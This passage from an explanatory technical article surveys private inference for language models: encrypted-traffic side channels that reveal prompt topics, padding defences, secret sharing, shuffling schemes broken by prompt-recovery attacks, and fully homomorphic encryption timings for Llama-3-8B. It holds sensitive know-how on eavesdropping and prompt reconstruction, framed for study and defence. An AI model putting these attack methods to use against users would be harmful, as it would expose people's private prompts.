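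In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or tested whether software could recognise a topic from these patterns. They used a language model to help write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal. They put each version to 28 commercially available models up to 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained three kinds of classifier to separate the two groups and tested them on phrasings not used in training.

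Whisper Leak scores each classifier by combining precision, the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic, with recall, the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent. The best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models. (The paper's text puts all 17 above 98 percent, but its detailed results show only 13 that high.) The lowest score was 71 percent, for one of Amazon's models.

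False alarms matter more in real surveillance than in this test, where nearly half of the recorded conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated the results with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations with no false alarms.

That projection is fragile. For OpenAI's o1-mini, catching half of the target conversations instead of a fifth reduced the projected precision from 100 percent to 10.5 percent. A single false alarm in about 2,340 unrelated questions would explain the drop. At that rate, 10,000 conversations would produce 4.27 false alarms and 0.5 correct detections on average, and 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5 percent. "No false alarms" therefore probably means none in a test of a few thousand questions, which is too few to show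 what would happen in 10,000 conversations.

McDonald and Bar Or acknowledge that they are extrapolating. Microsoft's announcement, *Whisper Leak* (2025), includes the same caveat but still concludes that a government or internet provider could "reliably identify" people who ask about sensitive subjects. The experiments strongly support the narrower claim that topics leave recognisable patterns. An eavesdropper who collected more data, or watched the same person for months, could also do better than the researchers.

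Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond one topic. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten models on their own server. From the traffic alone, their classifier sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising and writing code, with an average accuracy of 76.7 percent, compared with about 17 percent for guessing. But the test included only prompts from those six categories, and all the exchanges came from 60 prompts repeated many times, so classifying real traffic would be much harder for an eavesdropper.

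### What padding hides and what it costs

McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined or did not reply. OpenAI's method, which Microsoft copied, adds a field called "obfuscation" to each piece of the answer and fills it with random text of varying length. Mistral added a similar field called "p".

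With this padding, a packet of 107 bytes might contain "tablets" and no padding, or "two" and four random characters. When McDonald and Bar Or tested the padding on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that Microsoft also hosts, the classifier's score fell from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical. That may be true of current attacks, but the classifier still scored higher on the padded model than on several models without padding, including Google's Gemini models.

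Random padding leaves the timing unchanged. It also hides individual words much better than the length of a long answer, because its effect on the total size largely averages out. Suppose each packet gets between 0 and 15 extra bytes, with every number equally likely, so that the average is 7.5 bytes and the standard deviation is about 4.6. Over 400 packets, the padding adds an average of 3,000 bytes, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 × √400 = 92. An eavesdropper who counts the packets can subtract 3,000 bytes from the total and estimate the length of a 1,600-byte answer to within about 6 percent.

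Providers can also send several tokens together. In simulations, sending five at a time removed most of the risk for most of the models tested, but it makes the text appear in bursts. Providers can also mix fake packets with the real ones, which keeps the text smooth but doubles or triples the traffic. This lowered the classifier's score for GPT-4o mini by only about five points.

### Length and timing outside the sealed machine

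*The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) attributes such leaks to designing systems for efficiency, not to defects in the encryption. If a system sends short answers in small packets as soon as they are ready, an observer can tell from the encrypted traffic that the answers are short and when they were ready.

Running the model in a TEE doesn't prevent this leak, because the answer has to leave the TEE to reach the user. Software inside the TEE could pad the answer first, but developers have to build that in, and Meta left the visible length of WhatsApp's encrypted answers unresolved after its audit. A relay doesn't help against a neighbour on the same Wi-Fi either, since the neighbour can see the traffic before it reaches the relay and may already know whose phone it is.

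Encrypted computation would prevent the leak that TDXRay exploits. Under fully homomorphic encryption, the server never decrypts the words it processes, so which part of memory it reads can't depend on them. But the server's operator and anyone watching the network can still count the encrypted tokens going in and out and measure how long the work takes.

To hide the length completely, a service would have to make every prompt and answer the same size and send them at a fixed pace. If it padded every answer to 500 tokens, a 20-token reply would use 25 times as many tokens as it needed. For ordinary text, padding adds little data, though the user may have to wait longer. Under encrypted computation, it adds much more work, because the server can't distinguish padding from real tokens and has to do the full calculation for all of them.

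## Splitting or scrambling a prompt between servers

Sealed hardware has to hold the readable prompt at some point, which is why attacks such as TEE.fail and TDXRay are worth attempting. With secure multiparty computation (MPC), no server has to hold the readable prompt. In the simplest form, the user's device splits the prompt into random-looking parts and sends each to a different server. The servers run the model on these parts and return parts of an answer, which only the device can put together.

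### Calculating with shares

Suppose the secret is the number 7, and all arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 99, returning to 0 after 99. The device picks a random number, say 58, and sends it to server A. It sends 49 to server B, because 58 + 49 = 107, which counts as 7. Cryptographers call 58 and 49 shares. Neither server learns anything about the secret from its own share, because the device was just as likely to send it that number for any other secret.

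The servers can add secrets without communicating. If a second secret, 5, has the shares 91 and 14, server A adds 58 and 91 to get 49, while server B adds 49 and 14 to get 63. Together these make 112, which counts as 12, the correct sum. The servers can also multiply a secret by a number they both know without communicating.

Multiplying two secrets, *x* = 7 and *y* = 5, is harder, because each server has only half of each. The usual solution, which the cryptographer Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses a "triple" prepared in advance. It consists of two random numbers, *a* and *b*, and their product, *c*. The servers hold shares of all three:

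| | Server A | Server B | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 58 | 49 | 7 |
| *y* | 91 | 14 | 5 |
| *a* | 60 | 44 | 4 |
| *b* | 81 | 22 | 3 |
| *c* | 35 | 77 | 12 |

The servers first work out *x* − *a* = 3 and *y* − *b* = 2 and reveal both results to each other. They then use the fact that

*xy* = *c* + (*x* − *a*)*b* + (*y* − *b*)*a* + (*x* − *a*)(*y* − *b*).

Server A calculates 35 + 3 × 81 + 2 × 60 + 3 × 2 = 404, which counts as 4. Server B calculates 77 + 3 × 22 + 2 × 44 = 231, which counts as 31. Their results add up to 35, which is 7 × 5.

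Revealing the 3 does not expose the 7, because neither server has the value of *a*. But the servers can safely use each triple only once. If they used *a* = 4 again for a secret 9, they would reveal a 5, and both could calculate that the second secret was 2 larger than the first.

### Why softmax takes so many messages

To multiply two secrets, the servers must exchange messages, but they can do thousands of multiplications in one exchange if none depends on another's result. A whole matrix multiplication therefore takes a single exchange. The other steps of a language model are slower because their parts have to be done in order.

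One such step, softmax, helps the model decide how much attention to pay to each earlier token. It turns a list of scores *s*₁, …, *s*ₙ into weights that add up to 1:

weight of token *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ)).

Servers that can only add and multiply have to approximate the exponentials and the division with chains of multiplications. They usually find the largest score first, to keep the numbers in range. This requires comparisons, which are difficult because neither server can tell how large a secret is from its own share. If server A holds 58, the secret is 7 when server B holds 49, but 98 when server B holds 40. Finding the largest of 128 scores takes seven rounds of comparisons, as in a knockout tournament, and a single comparison can take several exchanges between the servers. The model's activation functions also need comparisons, because they use different formulas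 for different ranges of numbers.

The servers repeat all of this in every layer for every new token. Suppose a model has 32 layers and needs 50 exchanges in each, or 1,600 per token. If the servers are in the same building and an exchange takes 0.1 milliseconds, they wait 0.16 seconds per token for messages. If they are in distant cities and an exchange takes 40 milliseconds, they wait 64 seconds per token.

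### Larger models, but still minutes per answer

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, audited 62 cryptographic systems published since 2022. Five of them show how the field developed:

| System | Who computes | Parameters | Time per token | Data exchanged per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron (2022) | Two parties | 0.34 billion | Does not generate text | Does not generate text |
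| PUMA (2023) | Three parties | 7 billion | 164 seconds | 2.1 GB |
| BOLT (2024) | Two parties | 0.11 billion | Does not generate text | Does not generate text |
| SIGMA (2024) | Two parties and a dealer | 13 billion | 38 seconds, after preparation | 19 GB, plus 419 GB of prepared keys |
| BumbleBee (2025) | Two parties | 7 billion | 832 seconds | 5.6 GB |

At these speeds, a 200-token summary of the doctor's message would take about two hours with SIGMA, nine with PUMA and 46 with BumbleBee. SIGMA is fastest partly because a "dealer" prepares keys in advance, which let each server do its part of a comparison with little communication. SIGMA's 38 seconds per token does not include the time to create and deliver those keys.

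The figures are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. PUMA's title gives five minutes for inference on a 7-billion-parameter model. According to *Cascade*, by Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, that is the time to process a 128-token prompt, while the table shows only the time for one further token. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 possible pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable.

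Since 2024, no fully encrypted system has run a conventional model larger than SIGMA's, which has 13 billion parameters. FLUTE reached 70 billion by encrypting only part of the computation. CryptoMoE runs a model with 16.4 billion parameters, but the model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. Recent work has mostly made smaller models faster. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) made SIGMA's approach 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast and its keys 20 to 24 percent smaller. If the same speedup held for SIGMA's largest model, each token would take 25 to 31 seconds.

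Hybrid systems use homomorphic encryption for the matrix multiplications and secret sharing for steps such as softmax, and converting the data at each switch takes time. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) redesigned these conversions in *EncFormer*. On average, their system took less than half as long as BumbleBee and about a tenth as long as BOLT, but they tested it only on small models such as BERT and GPT-2.

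Long prompts are also a problem because attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length quadruples the work. *FESC* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaced attention with Mamba-2, a design whose work grows in proportion to the length. Its 12-layer model took 77 minutes to process a 2,048-token document on one Nvidia A100 GPU, or 36 minutes on four.

Commercial assistants use much larger models. Das and colleagues estimate that a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 115 seconds per token with SIGMA's method, 27 minutes with PUMA's and 2.3 hours with BumbleBee's. An ordinary server needs tens of milliseconds. SIGMA's method would also require 1.4 terabytes of new keys for each pass through the model, and delivering them over a fast local network would take 20 minutes. These figures are extrapolated to a model five times as large as any measured, so they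 are more reliable as a guide to the scale of the problem than as exact times.

### Who would run the other server?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) between two servers guarantees that neither learns the content of a prompt, as long as they never combine their shares of it and, in most systems, both follow the protocol. Each server can still see some details, such as the prompt's length. If the servers do combine their shares, they can reconstruct the prompt, and the user has no way of finding out.

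A dealer is another party that must not collude with the servers. In the example, the dealer knows that *a* is 4 and each server knows that *x* − *a* is 3, so the dealer and either server can together work out that *x* is 7. Ma and colleagues assume a dealer but don't specify who it would be.

Of the 62 systems in the audit, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties and only four protect against a party that breaks the rules. A dishonest server could change its 58 to 68, for example, which would turn the secret 7 into 17. Most of these systems aren't designed to detect the change, so a user could receive a wrong medical summary.

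In two-party systems such as BOLT and EncFormer, the second party is the user's own device. This is the best protection against collusion, since users have no reason to help the server expose their own prompts. But the device must take part in every exchange. At BumbleBee's 5.6 gigabytes per token, a 200-token answer would use more than a terabyte of data. On a connection of 100 megabits per second, sending the data for one token would take over seven minutes.

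Alternatively, a second company could run one of the servers. WhatsApp already depends on Fastly not to collude with Meta, but Fastly only forwards traffic. An MPC partner would have to help compute every answer on hardware comparable to the provider's, and the provider would presumably pay for this. The partner would also need the model's weights. A provider that wanted to keep the weights secret could split them into shares too, but then the matrix multiplications would also require triples and exchanges between the servers.

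The two companies would also have to be independent in practice. If both rented machines from the same cloud host, the host might be able to collect both shares. If both operated in one country, its government could order them to hand over their shares. Putting the servers in different countries would reduce that risk but slow every exchange.

### Shuffling instead of encrypting

Because softmax and similar steps cause much of the delay, some researchers have proposed letting one party carry them out on readable but shuffled numbers. Inside a model, each token becomes a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

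*PermLLM* (2024), by Zheng, Chen and colleagues, uses secret sharing for most of the work and shuffling for the slow steps. With a 6-billion-parameter model, it generated a token every three seconds over a long-distance network, whereas PUMA took 164 seconds on a fast local network. Two other schemes, STIP and Centaur, also reveal shuffled hidden states. The designers of all three schemes argued that nobody could undo the shuffling by trying every order. For 4,096 numbers, the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits.

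That argument turned out to be wrong. In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recovered prompts from hidden states almost perfectly. An earlier version, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), describes their tests on shuffled states, which used 1,000 passages of up to 50 tokens and two open models, Google's Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers applied the kind of shuffling PermLLM uses for softmax, which reorders both the tokens and the numbers within each list. They still recovered every token in 99.0 to 99.9 percent of the passages with Gemma and in 97.6 to 98.9 percent with Llama, depending on the layer. They concluded that PermLLM, STIP and Centaur were insecure.

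The attacker needs the model's weights, which anyone can download if the model is open. In STIP and Centaur, the server's shuffled copy of the weights is enough for the attack. The researchers had not broken a less restricted kind of shuffling that mixes numbers from different tokens.

Shuffling fails because it changes the order of the numbers in a hidden state but not their values. Different prompts almost never produce the same numbers, so an attacker can identify the prompt without recovering the original order. The work required grows only in proportion to the prompt's length, because these models process text in one direction.

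### A proof and an argument from difficulty

Secret sharing comes with a proof that one share reveals nothing about the secret, however much computing power an attacker has. The proof depends on assumptions, such as random shares and servers that don't collude, but a user can ask whether each one holds. Hybrid systems also assume that nobody can break their encryption, which cryptographers have tried to do for years.

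There are too many possible shuffles for an attacker to try them all, but a better attack might still succeed. PermLLM acknowledges that it relies on a "non-standard security assumption", but calls the loss of privacy negligible.

STIP and Centaur also cite a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of how closely two sets of data resemble each other statistically. They use it to argue that a shuffled hidden state reveals less about the input than a single number calculated from that input would. Thomas and colleagues point out that even a single number may be enough to identify the input. For example, a patient number looks nothing like the patient's name, but anyone with the hospital's register can use it to find the name. The theorem also ignores attention, which makes each token's hidden state depend on the tokens before it.

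In the earlier version of the study, adding a little random noise to the shuffled numbers reduced the overlap between the recovered and original text from 100 percent to about 7 percent, without making the model noticeably worse. Ten times as much noise ruined the model. The researchers warned that an improved attack might still succeed, and *Hidden No More* reports that their attack works against various defences based on noise.

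### Giving each machine a few words

The team's defence, Cascade, divides the tokens among many machines so that none sees the whole prompt. The attack becomes impractical when a machine is missing enough tokens in a row. With Gemma's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, for instance, there are about 10²⁷ ways to fill a gap of five.

Cascade is much faster than MPC. On BERT-Large, a model with about 340 million parameters, a version of Cascade using 18 machines processed a 128-token prompt in 1.6 seconds, while PUMA, an MPC system, took 74 seconds. Cascade exchanged 0.2 gigabytes of data, compared with PUMA's 27. Thomas and colleagues claim only that Cascade resists the attacks they tried, not that it is provably secure.

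It also reveals some of the prompt directly. In one arrangement they recommend, eight machines each receive an eighth of the tokens, in groups of eight consecutive tokens. One machine could therefore read "stop taking warfarin" in the doctor's message, even if it could not reconstruct the rest. If the machines colluded, they could reassemble the whole message.

Split inference is a simpler method in which the user's device runs the first few layers of the model and sends the hidden states to a server, or to several volunteers' computers, which run the remaining layers. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, tested three attackers with different resources. Two recovered more than 90 percent of the prompt, and the third typically recovered over half with few queries to the model and no additional data.

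Shuffling can also fail to protect the provider. Some systems send shuffled intermediate values to the user's device, which does the slow steps. In *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that shuffling protects the model's weights less well than earlier researchers had claimed.

### Removing the sensitive parts first

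A user without a second server can also try to keep private details out of the prompt. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, compared eight ways of protecting requests and measured four of them on 1,300 invented prompts. They marked the sensitive details in each prompt, then counted how many still reached the cloud in full or in part:

| Method | Personal data | Passwords and keys | Indirect descriptions of people | Company code |
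|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace detected details with placeholders | 15.3% | 31.8% | 95.0% | 58.5% |
| Replace details and add random word changes | 17.6% | 30.3% | 95.0% | 51.7% |
| Replace details and rephrase | 13.9% | 31.6% | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| Answer easy prompts on the device | 6.3% | 24.2% | 46.8% | 59.9% |
| Answer easy prompts on the device, replace details and rephrase the others | 0.6% | 6.4% | 43.6% | 31.3% |

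The 0.6 percent figure is low mostly because a small model on the device classified 94 percent of the prompts with personal data as easy enough to answer itself. The researchers did not measure how good those answers were. They did test how placeholders affected quality, and another model rated answers to the original prompts above answers to the prompts with placeholders 75 to 80 percent of the time.

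One study only simulated split inference, homomorphic encryption and secure multi-party computation (MPC), and gave each a leak rate of zero because the device sends no readable tokens. The zero is misleading for split inference, since Luo and colleagues could recover most of a prompt from the hidden states.

Indirect descriptions were the hardest to protect. In a separate test of 20 such prompts, a model could still identify the person or organisation in 19 after the software replaced the details it detected, and in all 20 after rephrasing. A question about a finance chief whose wife works for a competitor contains no name to remove, and removing the relationship would remove most of the question.

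## Llama 3 under fully homomorphic encryption

With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the user's device encrypts the prompt, a single server computes on the encrypted numbers without the key, and the device decrypts the result. Because there is only one server, the user doesn't have to rely on two companies not to collude. By 2026 several research groups had run Meta's Llama-3-8B this way. Their systems took between 20 seconds and six minutes to process a short prompt. By most estimates, generating each token of the answer takes several minutes.

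### Adding two numbers without seeing them

Suppose all arithmetic uses the numbers 0 to 999, returning to 0 after 999, and the device's secret key is 37. To encrypt the number 3, the device first multiplies it by 100, which leaves room for small errors. It picks a random number, 412, and multiplies it by the key to get 15,244, which counts as 244. Then it adds 244, 300 and a small random error, 2. The ciphertext, or encrypted number, is the pair (412, 546). The device encrypts 4 in the same way:

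| Number | Random number | Random number × 37 | Number × 100 | Error | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 412 | 244 | 300 | 2 | (412, 546) |
| 4 | 158 | 846 | 400 | 3 | (158, 249) |

A server that doesn't know the key can add the two pairs, which gives (570, 795). The device multiplies 570 by 37 to get 21,090, which counts as 90. It then subtracts 90 from 795 to get 705, which it rounds to 700 and reads as 7, the correct sum.

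The errors, 2 and 3, have also added up to 5. The server can multiply a ciphertext by a number it knows, but this multiplies the error as well. Once the error passes 50, the device rounds to the wrong hundred. The server can therefore do only a limited amount of computation before the error ruins the result.

The errors keep the key secret. Without them, anyone who knew a few encrypted messages could write equations for the key and solve them with ordinary algebra. The errors make every equation slightly wrong, so finding the key becomes a problem called learning with errors. An attacker could try all 1,000 keys in this example, but real systems replace the single numbers with polynomials that have tens of thousands of coefficients. Learning with errors is closely related to finding short distances in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, so cryptographers call the assumption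 that it is hard a lattice assumption.

### Slots, levels and bootstrapping

The Llama systems use a scheme called CKKS, named after Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song, who published it in 2017. CKKS leaves the error in the result, so 705 would decode to 7.05, a close approximation of 7. This suits neural networks because they tolerate small inaccuracies.

With common settings, a CKKS ciphertext has 32,768 slots, each holding one number. Llama-3-8B represents each token as 4,096 numbers, so one ciphertext holds eight tokens and a 128-token prompt fills 16 ciphertexts.

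The server can add or multiply two ciphertexts slot by slot and rotate the slots, but it can't directly pick out one number. To sum the slots (3, 1, 4, 2), it rotates them by two places to get (4, 2, 3, 1) and adds the two lists, which gives (7, 3, 7, 3). It then rotates the result by one place and adds again, so every slot contains 10.

Matrix multiplication works in a similar way. Suppose the server has to multiply a matrix with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by the encrypted list (5, 6). It multiplies the list by the matrix's diagonal, (1, 4), to get (5, 24). It then rotates the list to (6, 5) and multiplies it by the other diagonal, (2, 3), to get (12, 15). Adding the two results gives (17, 39), the correct product. The arrangement of numbers in slots is called packing, and it largely determines how many rotations the server needs.

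A ciphertext also allows only a limited number of multiplications in a row. If two numbers are each scaled by 100, their product is scaled by 10,000, so the server divides it by 100 to restore the scale. Each division shrinks the range of numbers the ciphertext can hold and uses up one level in CKKS, so a ciphertext with 13 levels allows 13 multiplications in a row.

After that the server has to bootstrap the ciphertext. It runs the decryption procedure on encrypted data, using an encrypted copy of the secret key from the device, so the numbers never appear in readable form. This produces a new ciphertext for nearly the same numbers, with most of its levels restored. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) measured 368 milliseconds for one bootstrap on an Nvidia H100 GPU, about a thousand times as long as a multiplication. *TurboFHE* (You,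 Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18.8 milliseconds on the same type of GPU with different settings, so the time depends heavily on the software and settings.

Encrypted inference also takes a lot of memory and bandwidth. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Cerium* that Llama-3-8B would need 112 terabytes of memory under CKKS, mainly because the server has to convert the model's weights, which ordinarily take up about 16 gigabytes, into polynomials. Their compression method reduces the requirement more than a hundredfold. The device must also send the server the keys for rotations and bootstrapping, which typically total 10 to 50 gigabytes. Uploading 50 gigabytes at 100 megabits per second would take over an hour, although the device could reuse the keys for later requests.

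### One layer of Llama 3

*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Themis. The device splits the doctor's message into tokens, looks up the 4,096 numbers for each one and encrypts them. Because the device does the lookup, the server never runs the step that TDXRay exploited. The server keeps the model's weights unencrypted and runs the encrypted numbers through 32 layers.

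Each layer first normalises every token's numbers, which means rescaling them to a standard size, and then multiplies them by weights to produce a query, a key and a value for each token. The multiplication is relatively easy because the server has the weights in unencrypted form and only the tokens are encrypted.

In the attention step, the server compares each token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones. Here the queries and keys are both encrypted, and multiplying two ciphertexts takes more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a known number. Softmax turns the resulting scores into weights, which the server uses to combine the values. If the token "it" in the doctor's message refers to "warfarin", the model connects the two in this step without the server learning which tokens are connected.

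After another multiplication by known weights and another normalisation, the feed-forward block expands each token from 4,096 numbers to 14,336. It applies the SiLU activation function to half of the expanded data and reduces the result back to 4,096 numbers.

Fan and colleagues timed these steps in a typical layer. For comparison, they adapted THOR, a packing method that other researchers had designed for the much smaller model BERT:

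| Step | THOR's method (seconds) | Themis (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Queries, keys and values | 5.71 | 1.09 |
| Attention, including softmax | 11.70 | 1.40 |
| Multiplication after attention | 5.42 | 0.24 |
| Feed-forward block | 27.24 | 4.32 |
| Rearranging slots | 0.92 | 1.27 |
| Bootstrapping | 5.10 | 2.30 |
| Other | 4.56 | 0.01 |
| Whole layer | 60.87 | 11.12 |

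Themis gains most of its speed by handling the known weights more efficiently. THOR's layout divides the weights of each Llama layer into 425,984 pieces, and the server has to convert each piece into a polynomial. In the first layer, this preparation took 30 of the 41 seconds the server spent multiplying by the weights. Themis arranges the tokens so that the server can use a converted piece several times, which cut the preparation to about one second.

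### Replacing softmax with polynomials

As in MPC, the server can't directly calculate the exponentials, square roots and divisions that softmax, normalisation and SiLU need. It instead uses polynomials that approximate them over a limited range of inputs.

The exponential function e^x shows why the range matters. Between −1 and 0, the best straight line is wrong by at most 0.039. Between −2 and 0, the best straight line is wrong by up to 0.103. A parabola reduces the error over the wider range to 0.017, but it needs an extra multiplication. In general, a polynomial is accurate enough if its degree *d*, the highest power it contains, satisfies

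*d* ≥ *h* (*C* / *τ*)^(1/*s*),

where *h* is half the width of the range, *τ* is the largest error allowed, and *C* and *s* depend on how smooth the function is. If *s* is 2, doubling the range doubles this degree, and so does cutting the permitted error to a quarter. Very smooth functions can manage with a lower degree, but they still need more terms for a wider range or a smaller error.

A higher degree uses more levels, so it tends to require more bootstraps. *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) measured this for softmax over 1,024 tokens on an ordinary processor. When the scores lay between −8 and 8, a standard CKKS method took 149 seconds, with a typical error of about 0.00002. When they lay between −32 and 32, it took 234 seconds and the error rose to about 0.003. In the last layer of Llama-3-8B, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was over 105, wider than either range.

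Designers therefore try to make the range smaller before they choose a polynomial. Fan and colleagues rotate the model's internal coordinates so that one very large number becomes several moderate ones. For example, rotating the point (10, 0) by 45 degrees gives about (7.1, 7.1), so the largest number falls from 10 to 7.1. They can build most of these rotations into the weights in advance, without adding work to the encrypted calculation.

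The server uses a second trick for softmax. It divides all the scores by a power of two, applies the exponential to these smaller numbers, and then repeatedly squares the resulting weights and divides each square by the sum of the squares. If two tokens have weights of 0.6 and 0.4 at half the true scores, the squares are 0.36 and 0.16. Dividing by their sum, 0.52, gives 0.69 and 0.31, the same weights the full scores would give. Most layers need two rounds, and the last needs five.

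Fan and colleagues also allow larger errors where the model can tolerate them. For SiLU, they raised the error limit from about 0.0002 to 0.02, which reduced the average polynomial degree from 64 to 23. In an unencrypted test on eight passages of 128 tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose only from 12.67 to 12.79. The paper has placeholders where the encrypted model's perplexity should be. It reports that three encrypted runs on one prompt all produced the expected next token, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about long answers.

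A polynomial can also be very inaccurate outside its intended range. Fan and colleagues widened each range by 20 percent as a precaution. In ROSETTA's tests, two other methods, NEXUS and *MOAI* (2026), failed completely on Llama-3-8B because they relied on a fixed maximum score that did not cover the model's real scores.

### Reading the prompt

On a single H100, Themis processed a 128-token prompt in 366.4 seconds and used up to 58.9 GiB of GPU memory. The adapted THOR method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware, 4.5 times as long. Both times cover the 32 layers on the server and exclude encryption on the user's device.

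Themis is not the fastest system. You et al. processed 128 private tokens in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. They used a different packing method, rebuilt from the description of a system called Sylph, and wrote a compiler that automatically divides the work between GPUs. Sylph's designers reported 20 seconds on eight GPUs of another type. Jayashankar et al. took 43 seconds on several GPUs.

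Much of this progress has come from better software for the same mathematics. When You and colleagues ran THOR's original BERT calculation through their compiler, it finished 24.5 times as fast as THOR's designers had reported. But each added GPU helps less, because many steps have to wait for earlier ones. The Llama calculation ran only 3.7 times as fast on eight H100s as on one.

### Writing the answer one token at a time

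Once the server has processed the prompt, it handles only one new token at each step. That token's 4,096 numbers fill an eighth of a CKKS ciphertext, but the server takes as long to multiply or bootstrap this ciphertext as a full one, so the work does not fall in proportion to the number of tokens.

*Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) fills the empty slots with copies of the token, so that each copy can be multiplied by a different part of the weights. For a typical matrix in Llama-3-8B, this reduces the number of rotations from 252 to 52. Cachemir also keeps an encrypted KV cache, which takes up about 17 gigabytes for 1,024 tokens, compared with about 134 megabytes in the unencrypted model.

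With these changes, Cachemir estimates that one layer takes 3.02 seconds per token on an Nvidia A100 GPU, including 1.78 seconds for bootstrapping. All 32 layers would take 97 seconds, which is the basis for the claim of under 100 seconds per token. The 97-second figure is the sum of the times for separate parts of the model.

ROSETTA, which shares some of Cachemir's authors, rebuilt Cachemir in its own software and estimated that it takes 8.16 minutes per token on an A100, about five times as long as Cachemir reports. Both papers give roughly 4.25 hours per token on ordinary processors, so they differ mainly in how much a GPU helps. ROSETTA's own method takes 5.18 minutes per token. It uses CKKS for most of the work but switches to another encryption scheme for some difficult functions. The second scheme handles one number at a time and can look up the answer in a table, which suits the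 single division in softmax.

Another difficulty, raised in Kanpak and Unat's October paper, is that in Cachemir the next token has to come from outside the encrypted calculation. The server would send the device encrypted scores for every possible token, and the device would decrypt them, choose a token, encrypt it and send it back. The device would therefore have to stay connected for the whole answer.

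Kanpak and Unat built a system called AR-HE that lets the phone disconnect. The server compares the scores under encryption and produces an encrypted list with a 1 for the winning token and a 0 for every other. It then multiplies this list by the table that contains each token's numbers. With three possible tokens, the calculation might be

0 × (2, 5) + 1 × (7, 1) + 0 × (4, 4) = (7, 1).

The server does the same work for every entry, so it doesn't learn which one it selected. It then feeds the result back into the model as the next token.

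The researchers ran GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million parameters, under fully homomorphic encryption. Each token took 544 seconds on an H100, down from 4,715 before they optimised the process, and reading a 32-token prompt took 77 minutes. They only projected the time for Llama-3-8B, estimating at least 1,569 seconds per token.

The encrypted model also does not always choose the same token as the unencrypted model. Kanpak and Unat tested a very small model on prompts of 13 different lengths, and the outputs matched for all but one. They used random weights because the values don't affect speed, so their experiments don't show how well a trained model would write.

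### Nearly three hours for 100 tokens

A rough cost for a 100-token summary of the doctor's message combines Themis's time for the prompt with Cachemir's original estimate for each token:

366 + 100 × 100 = 10,366 seconds,

or nearly three hours. This combines two systems that use different GPUs and different packing, so nobody could run exactly this calculation. It is only an illustration, and the later measurements suggest that it is optimistic. *MOAI* reports 26.94 seconds for one layer with a single token, averaged over a batch, which would make about 14 minutes for 32 layers. The estimates for generating the tokens alone are:

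| Estimate for Llama-3-8B | Time per token | Time for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cachemir, original estimate | Under 100 seconds | Under 2.8 hours |
| ROSETTA | 5.2 minutes | 8.6 hours |
| Cachemir, as rebuilt for ROSETTA | 8.2 minutes | 13.6 hours |
| MOAI, averaged over a batch | 14 minutes | 24 hours |
| AR-HE, with the phone offline | At least 26 minutes | At least 44 hours |

Without encryption, the same model would generate 100 tokens in about 0.8 seconds on an A100. To produce each token, the GPU has to read all 16 gigabytes of weights from its memory, which takes roughly 8 milliseconds at about 2 terabytes a second. Cachemir's original estimate is about 12,000 times as long. Das and colleagues cite another review that put the gap between encrypted and ordinary inference at roughly four orders of magnitude. The difference in cost is probably even larger, because an ordinary server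 can answer many people at once, while each of these encrypted systems occupies at least one expensive GPU for a single prompt.

These speeds are too slow for conversation, but an encrypted model could still be useful for a task that needs only one short output and can wait. For example, a hospital might use one to sort a letter into one of five categories overnight.

### What the proof covers

The privacy proof applies to an honest-but-curious server. Kanpak and Unat compare a server that receives the encrypted prompt with one that receives only encrypted zeros. Both would perform the same operations in the same order. A server that could distinguish the real prompt from the zeros could also break the encryption, which cryptographers believe would require solving a version of the learning-with-errors problem. Under that assumption, the server learns nothing about the words of the prompt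 or the answer.

This is a stronger basis for privacy than the other systems offer, because the user doesn't have to trust a chip maker, a data centre or a second company. An attacker who read the server's memory with the TEE.fail equipment would find only ciphertexts. Kanpak and Unat estimate that the best known attack on their settings would take about 2^141 operations, far more than any existing computer could perform.

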